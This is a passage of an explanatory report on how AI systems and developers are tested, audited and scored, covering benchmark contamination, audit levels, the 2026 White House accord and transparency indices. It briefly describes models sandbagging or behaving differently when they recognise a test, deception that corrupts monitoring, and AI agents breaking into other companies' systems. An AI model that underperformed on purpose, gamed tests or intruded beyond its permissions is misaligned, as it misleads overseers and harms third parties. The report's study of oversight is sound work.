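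Developers can avoid some of this by adding a second safeguard. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous answer reaches a patient once in a million conversations, and a tester can check each part with a few thousand trials. The difficulty is then showing that the mistakes are unrelated, since a filter built on the same language model might miss exactly the errors that the chatbot makes.

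### Leaked questions and recognised tests

Developers train language models on text from the web, which includes many published test questions. A model that has seen the answers may do well without having the ability being tested. For example, if 30% of a test has leaked and the model gets all of those questions right, but only 80% of the rest, it will score 86% and pass a minimum of 85% that it should have failed. *TrustLDM* warns that fixed test sets make both leakage and manipulation of public rankings easier.

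Raza and colleagues propose to discard a benchmark's result when their measure of contamination reaches 0.40, and to report that the quality it tests was not measured. This is better than reporting a false score, but the cut-off is fairly high, so scores with contamination below it could still be inflated.

Keeping the questions private gives stronger protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an outside tester's questions without consent. Testers can also hide distinctive pieces of text, called canaries, among the questions. If a later model can reproduce a canary, its developer has probably trained it on the test.

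Keeping a test secret doesn't help if a model can recognise the test's form. The bank's pairs of applications, identical except for a name, are easy to spot, and a model might treat the two applicants equally in the test but not in real files. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to stay below a safety threshold. In either case, running more trials of the same kind would make the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

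Testers can look for such behaviour by making tests resemble real use, comparing the results with records from the live product, and examining the model's internal workings. The last method requires much more access than most outsiders get.

### From the model to the product

Guldimann and colleagues tested models in isolation, as most suites do. But the bank will use a product, and the company that sells it can change its instructions, filters or tools without changing the model. Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift. If the seller gives the loan assistant web search after the test, the assistant might find information about applicants that wasn't in the 1,000 invented files.

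A product can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as an agent by taking a series of steps that each look harmless. Strong controls can also make a worrying model safe enough to use, so a bad model score is a reason to examine the product but doesn't prove that the product is dangerous.

### Who does the checking, and with what access

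Anyone who checks a model can support only the claims that their access allows:

| Method | Access needed | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Whatever the company already has | The company looked for a problem and reports what it found |
| Third-party evaluation | At least the ability to put questions to the model | This version behaved in this way in these tests |
| Government testing | A model before its release, and sometimes its written reasoning and internal documents | The model showed, or did not show, a particular dangerous ability |
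| Assurance case | Evidence about the whole product, its users and its controls | The product is acceptable for this use, as long as the stated assumptions hold |

A company that assesses its own model has the best access to it and knows where it is weak. But self-assessment is the least credible kind of check, because the company also decides which tests to run and which results to publish. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting manufacturers certify too much of their own work.

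Third-party evaluators have less reason than developers to rate a model favorably, but they usually know less about it. As of December 2025, most had the same access as ordinary customers, so they could see a model's answers but not how the developer had trained it or whether other versions behaved differently. Companies took part voluntarily, and evaluators depended on their goodwill for deeper access and sometimes for money.

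The British and American AI institutes test some models before release and have had deeper access than most outsiders. Governments can also draw on secret knowledge, which is useful for questions about weapons. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can do most of the checking, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with new models. They would prefer that private auditors do most of it, while governments set minimum standards and punish negligence. They also see an advantage in dividing power over AI oversight among institutions.

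An assurance case is less a separate kind of test than a way of organising the evidence. DNV (2026), a Norwegian company that assesses ships and energy systems, describes it as a structured argument that connects a claim to evidence, assumptions and reasons. DNV stresses that the argument should cover the entire system, including the people who use it, and that the company should update it as the system changes. For the loan assistant, the main claim might be that women and men with equal finances have nearly equal chances of a loan. It would depend on at least four others:

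- The test measured the kind of discrimination that matters, which the bank supports by explaining its definition and metric.
- The assistant passed, which it supports with the results and their margin of error.
- The version in use is the version that the tester examined, which it supports with records of every change.
- Loan officers don't bring the gap back when they overrule the assistant, which it supports with records of their decisions.

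If the bank were 90% sure of each claim, and the doubts were unrelated, it could be only about 66% sure that all four were true (0.9⁴). When the argument is written out, readers can see this and tell which evidence to improve first. A long list of benchmark scores would strengthen the second claim but not the fourth. The company that wants approval normally writes the case, and a skilled writer can make a weak argument look complete, so someone independent has to try to refute it.

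### Auditing the largest developers

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed proposal of 2026, would have outsiders check whether a model meets a requirement. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, also led the 2020 paper on verifiable claims and used to work on policy at OpenAI. In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Brundage had founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that campaigns for such audits. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, so they could benefit from demand for audits.

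Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company. Brundage makes the same case in a podcast interview, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). An audit of one public chatbot could be accurate and still miss a riskier model that only employees use. It could also find the chatbot secure even though the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected computer. Auditors would look at the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making.

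They propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, with access to several versions of one system and some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Months, with partial access to models' internals, decision records and staff in several departments | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas that nobody sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
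| 3 | Years, with full access and continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept an agreement even if it tried to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 for developers of advanced general-purpose AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the frontier. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They count the research organisation METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits.

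Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that California counts as a large developer. Cost is therefore a weak objection to auditing large developers, though not to auditing start-ups.

The bank would still need its own test. The proposed audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The description of these risks doesn't mention discrimination, and the audits focus on harms that are severe or widespread. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a good audit report on the developer would show the bank that its supplier is careful, but not that the loan assistant treats women fairly.

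### Who pays the auditor?

Like the EU's notified bodies, an auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to please it, even if the fee for the current audit is the same whatever the result. Brundage and colleagues give Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They propose several safeguards:

- The lead auditor owns no shares in the company, and everyone else on the team discloses any they hold.
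- Auditing firms don't sell consulting services to the companies they audit.
- People wait for a period before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction.
- A public body can inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation.

Some of these rules would be hard to apply in such a small industry. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's income often raises concern. A firm that audited six developers and did nothing else would get almost 17% of its income from each on average, and there are few developers at the frontier. Many of the experts who could do the work also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may need to be higher for AI, and that people with recent ties to AI companies could do narrow technical jobs under an independent lead auditor.

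The better solution is to stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. For example, a regulator could collect a fee from each developer and assign the auditor. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on some alternative by the end of 2026, before the current arrangement becomes harder to change. At level 3, they would require auditors to be paid by a source other than the developer.

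### Auditing without a settled standard

Sceptics can object that an audit needs detailed criteria. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules, but no comparable rules define how safe or fair a foundation model has to be. Without them, auditors might each apply their own preferences, or give a seal of approval that means very little. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no set of criteria for these audits is both widely accepted and detailed enough.

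They reply that auditors can start with the company's own claims and safety policies, existing laws and industry best practice, and add criteria from experts where these fall short. Auditors can answer many useful questions without a finished standard, such as whether the company ran the tests it described, whether it left out bad results, and whether the model it tested is the one it sells. Manheim similarly argues that audits in a new field should draw on best practice from older ones.

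The history of aviation supports starting certification before the rules are mature. The United States made some certification compulsory in 1926. Industry leaders supported this because they thought aircraft would not succeed commercially unless the government made them safer. The government tightened the standards considerably decades later, after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956, so waiting for mature rules would have meant decades without certification.

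However, auditing companies against their own promises can penalize those that make stricter promises. If two developers' models both have a gap of five percentage points between approval rates for men and women, the developer that promised a gap of at most ten points passes and the one that promised at most two fails.

The auditor can reduce this problem by publishing the gap, the method and the margin of error alongside the verdict. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, and to record the questions, measures and criteria before they see results. A bank could then compare the two models and apply its own limit. An applicant would still have to rely on the bank or a regulator to choose a limit that protects her.

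## Do developers do what the frameworks and their own pledges ask?

Most of the largest AI developers have signed at least one public pledge on safety since 2023. Outsiders can judge whether the companies keep these pledges mainly from what the companies publish about themselves. Developers publish a lot about what their models can do, which helps sell the models, but much less about training data, security and how people use the models.

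### What companies have promised

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to make eight commitments about their most powerful generative models. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe the commitments along these lines:

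- Testing: use internal and external red teams to look for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.
- Information sharing: tell governments and other companies about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
- Security: protect unreleased model weights, including from the company's own staff.
- Outside reports: reward people who find vulnerabilities.
- Provenance: help people to recognise AI-generated sound and images.
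- Public reporting: publish models' abilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety tests.
- Research: study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
- Public benefit: use AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

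The G7 governments published their Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023. It lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, on subjects such as risk management, data protection and transparency reports. Companies did not sign the code, unlike the White House commitments. Since February 2025 they have been able to answer an OECD questionnaire about how they apply it, and the OECD publishes their answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but the answers are self-reported.

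At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each framework had to explain the level at which the company would consider a risk intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This is the most demanding of the pledges, because keeping it could require a company to give up a product.

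President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that created a voluntary review to test "covered frontier models" before their release, according to PPC Land. Biden's order, by contrast, had required developers of very large models to share their safety test results. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the new order. Their support is weak evidence of what they will do when a review threatens to delay a valuable product.

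| Pledge | Main request | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Eight commitments on safety, security and public trust | No procedure for checking |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Eleven actions for developers of advanced AI | Companies' answers to the OECD |
| Seoul, 2024 | A safety framework with limits on risk | The public can read the frameworks |
| US order, June 2026 | Government review before release | Government reviewers, if the company takes part |
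| White House accord, September 2026 | Auditors, a board committee and internal controls | Auditors report to the company's board |

### The White House accord and its deadlines

The last pledge in the table is a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026. It followed incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated the draft. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it. Microsoft and Amazon sent leading figures to the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

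The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* describes four layers of control:

- An external auditor assesses whether the company's controls and monitoring work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.
- Internal controls monitor models during training and use, so that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
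- An internal team makes sure that all these controls work.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. It also had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the six companies and agreed on these:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
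| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

None of these deadlines had arrived by 6 December 2026, so nobody can yet say whether the companies met them. Some will be easy to meet. A company can hire an auditor by signing a contract on 31 December, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meetings,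 which is weaker than a promise. The standards due in January are internal, so each company can decide how strict they are.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's approach to independent assessment a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do this work, but the question is a good one. Zuckerberg said the auditors would report to company boards. If an auditor found that a developer's monitoring did not work, the board would know, but the public and the developer's customers might not.

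### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues conducted the most thorough study of any of these pledges. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the security commitment into three: whether the company describes how it protects model weights, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it allows access only to staff who need it.

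Two researchers scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and none otherwise. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributed many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments.

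The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. No company satisfied all 30 indicators. Every company reported what its models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teams had covered all the risks named in the commitments, and only those two had evidence of sharing non-public information with the government.

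Companies did best on provenance, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because only eight of the sixteen made models that produce sound or images, and the others could get full marks for having nothing to label. Palantir, which was not one of the eight, got four of its eleven points from this commitment. The eight relevant companies averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

They did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. The study also gives a figure of 22.9%, but this can't be right. Only five companies scored anything and none scored above two-thirds, so the average could not have exceeded:

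(5 × 2/3) / 16 ≈ 21%

The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities. This is more surprising than the result for security, because a company has some reason to keep its defences secret but needs to publicise a reward for it to attract many reports.

A company could score zero without breaking its promises, because only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish evidence. A company that had excellent security but published nothing about it would score zero, while another could get the point for a well-written policy that its staff ignored. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other actions seemed to conflict with them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

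We also can't tell from the scores what the companies would have done without the pledge. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the next eight. The first group may have tried harder, or the White House may have started with companies that already followed similar practices. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation.

They recommend that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role, and let the public verify the results. The 2026 accord only partly follows this advice. Its dates make it more precise than the 2023 commitments, and its auditors could see evidence that no outside researcher can. But Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promises as Anthropic, which mainly sells access to models, and the accord gives the public no right to see the results.

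### Safety frameworks that change

The Seoul pledge is easier to check in one respect, because anyone can see whether a framework is public. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that twelve developers had published one after the summit. Twenty companies had signed the pledge, so at least eight had apparently not kept this promise.

Developers can also change their frameworks after publishing them. Zhu collected every public version from the twelve developers and compared successive versions, commitment by commitment. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the company had to do, such as by raising a threshold or turning "must" into "may", and then checked whether readers would have learned of the change from the company's own account of the revision.

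Suppose a developer makes ten material changes. Its announcement clearly describes four, mentions three without explaining what changed ("we updated our approach to outside testing"), and omits the other three. Zhu calculates two rates:

- strict: (3 + 3) / 10 = 60% silent
- lenient: 3 / 10 = 30% silent

The real figures were close, at 64% and 30%. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. On the strict measure, 70% of these changes were not clearly announced, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

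Companies differed a good deal in how they disclosed changes to their frameworks. Since version 2.2 of its main framework, Anthropic has published marked-up copies that show every change, while xAI explained none of its four revisions. Developers also changed the text of nine files but kept the same web address or version number. Two people who had downloaded the same version could therefore have copies containing different promises.

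These results need some caution. An AI model did the first round of coding, and no one else independently repeated Zhu's coding. Zhu also designed the method and counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another, which raises the share of weakenings. But when reviewing the model's coding, Zhu mostly moved changes out of the "silent" category, which lowered the lenient rate.

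Weakening a commitment can be reasonable, since a developer may sensibly drop a test that its models have outgrown. But readers can't judge the decision if they don't know about it. California's SB 53 requires a justification for a revision but not a list of the changes, so a developer could cite "new evaluation methods" and leave readers to find the weaker limit themselves. Zhu recommends requiring a full list, which would be a very small burden on a company.

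### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five received a D or slightly lower. No company received more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI more capable than people.

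Expert grades can reflect quality, unlike yes-or-no indicators. A thin safety framework and a careful one would each earn a point for existing, but an expert can give the first a D and the second a B. But a grade depends on what the experts consider adequate. Someone who thinks superintelligent AI is far off might see little reason to fail a company for having no plan to control it. The experts also work largely from public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, so they can't see much more of a company's conduct than Wang and colleagues could.

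### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest-running measure of developers' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in October 2023. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe the third edition, which came out in December 2025 and appears to be the latest. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators in three groups:

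- Upstream (34 indicators): the data, labour, computing power and money that went into the model.
- Model (30): its design, abilities, risks and safeguards, and how the company released it.
- Downstream (36): who uses it and for what, which uses the company forbids, and how it monitors problems.

Each indicator is worth one point, and a company's score is the total. For example, a company earns a point for disclosing the computing power used in the final training run, but not if it mentions only "a large cluster". Two researchers score every indicator separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89% of the time. The companies then see their scores and can supply corrections or new information, which raised the average by almost ten points.

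Companies earn points for disclosing their practices, whether or not those practices are good. A company that disclosed paying its data labellers low wages could earn the same point as one that disclosed paying them generously. All indicators also count equally, so a company that withholds its safety tests can make up the lost point by publishing an organisation chart.

The average score in 2025 was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition. Writer, which sells models to businesses, came second with 72, and AI21 Labs came third with 66. Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14 each.

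The weakest areas were:

| Area | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| Usage data, such as how many people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Impact, such as which products and governments use the model | 29% |
| Where the training data came from | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time. None disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their test questions, so readers can't tell how much the overlap raised the scores.

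Developers have reasons to keep some of this secret. A company that lists its data sources may help copyright owners sue it, and Google argues that publishing how much computing power it uses would help competitors and attackers work out its methods. Wan and colleagues think these pressures only partly explain the secrecy, because IBM, which is in the same industry, earned every upstream point. But IBM is a weak counterexample. It put the total cost of one of its models at about $10 million, and it sells to businesses that want to know how a model was made. A company with a far more expensive model and hundreds of millions of consumers has more to lose from disclosure and fewer customers asking for it.

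The main scoring efforts produce quite different pictures of the same companies:

| | White House commitments, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | 35 |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | 46 |
| Google | 77% | C | 41 |
| Meta | 67% | D | 31 |
| IBM | 53% | Not graded | 95 |

The Transparency Index paper also gives scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but the published average matches only the scores in the table. A company's results can depend heavily on the questions asked. IBM disclosed far more than any other company about how it built its model, but its record on the White House commitments was only average.

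A developer can be fairly open about one product and secretive about another. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, rated 39 individual models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU AI Act calls for, and the average score was 64%. OpenAI's two open models each scored 31 out of 42, although the company did poorly on the Transparency Index with o3, whose weights it keeps private.

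### Has transparency declined?

The Index's average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The three figures don't measure quite the same thing, so they don't necessarily show that companies became more open for a year and then less open.

The sample changed in 2025, when the Index included four companies for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI). They averaged about 22. Among the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, the average fell by about six points, compared with 17 for the Index as a whole. Some of those nine improved while others declined. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

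The indicators changed too. Of the 100 used in 2025, the researchers kept only nine unchanged, adapted 36 from earlier ones and wrote 55 new ones. They also made several stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by clearly describing several abilities, even in very general terms. In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published exactly the same information in both years could therefore lose points.

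So did the way the researchers gathered information:

- In 2023 they searched for public documents themselves.
- In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on about 17 indicators each.
- In 2025 seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six with help from an AI agent.

In 2025 the companies that wrote their own reports scored an average of 54, and the others averaged 25. Part of the gap arises because a company can reveal information in its report that nobody could find by searching. The companies that refuse to write one may also be more secretive. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the change of method may explain some of the points they lost.

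Individual disclosures give better evidence of a decline. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power, and AI21 Labs said that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens. Neither gave the equivalent information in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. The researchers contacted more companies in 2025, but the number of reports also halved, from 14 to seven. The evidence supports a decline at several leading developers, but not a fall of 17 points across the industry.

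### Do requirements change what developers do?

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice averaged 45 points on the Transparency Index, compared with 34 for those that didn't. The gap is poor evidence that the Code made them more open. The Code came out in July 2025, after the researchers had collected most of their information, and the EU couldn't yet fine anyone. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the Code, think it had little effect on the scores.

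A selection effect is more likely, because a company that already publishes a lot gives up little by signing, while a secretive one has more reason to refuse. The groups are also very small. Without IBM, the gap between them would shrink to about four points, and without AI21 Labs, which didn't sign, it would grow to about 19.

The Code may have influenced what companies write about, if not how much they write. Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework after the Code's drafters chose it as one of the risks that signatories must assess. The Act's compulsory summaries of training data should be a better test, because companies must provide them whether or not they sign the Code. Wan and colleagues expect these summaries to raise scores in later editions.

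California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, similarly requires developers to publish information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares how companies responded. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published disclosures. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover everything the law requires, while OpenAI posted a short description that mentions publicly available data, data from partners, and information from users and trainers. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and force the company to speak.

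The law had some effect, since it led companies to publish new documents. But a novelist still couldn't tell from OpenAI's description whether the company had used her book, or even which websites it had copied. The description would also earn few points on the Transparency Index, which gives credit for naming the largest sources of each kind of data. Nobody used the same set of questions to measure what the companies disclosed in both 2025 and 2026, so this is not a proper before-and-after comparison.

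Public scoring may itself lead companies to disclose more. Wang and colleagues found that by the end of 2024, only five of 16 companies had published anything about how they protected model weights. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index had done so, partly because the researchers had asked them. The two studies cover different companies and use different criteria, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, some companies disclosed information when asked, though no law required it. This doesn't show whether they also improved their security.

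In the most direct experiment, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested in 2018 whether a code of ethics changes individual software developers' decisions. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short descriptions of ethical problems at work, and told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Those participants answered much like the others.

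This result supports Mittelstadt's doubts about principles without institutions, but the study tested a weak intervention. The participants made decisions about hypothetical situations, and no manager, regulator or colleague would hold them to the code. The result gives little reason to expect a company's engineers to behave differently because it has published its values. The study didn't test how engineers would act if ignoring a rule could cost the company 3% of its turnover.

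### Publishing a policy and following it

Suppose a developer promises that outside experts will test every new model for two weeks before release. A competitor then announces a better model, and the developer cuts the tests to three days without changing its published policy. The developer would keep any point it had earned for the policy, and Zhu's method would detect no revision. Outsiders would learn of the broken promise only if the developer admitted it, an employee spoke up or an auditor saw the records.

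Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns about cybersecurity months before one of its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the emails, executives called for faster testing of models, and the company did the testing without adequate security checks. OpenAI scored highest of the 16 companies in the study of the White House commitments. That score covered documents published by the end of 2024, so the report doesn't contradict it. But the study could not have used evidence like these emails, because the researchers counted only what companies chose to publish.

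Since January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework also breaks California law, which gives the attorney general a reason to request internal records. The auditors hired under the White House accord could examine the same records without waiting for a leak. To check the hypothetical developer, they would need only the testing period it promised, the dates of its tests and the release date. The accord currently lets the developer's board decide whether to disclose what the auditors find to anyone else.
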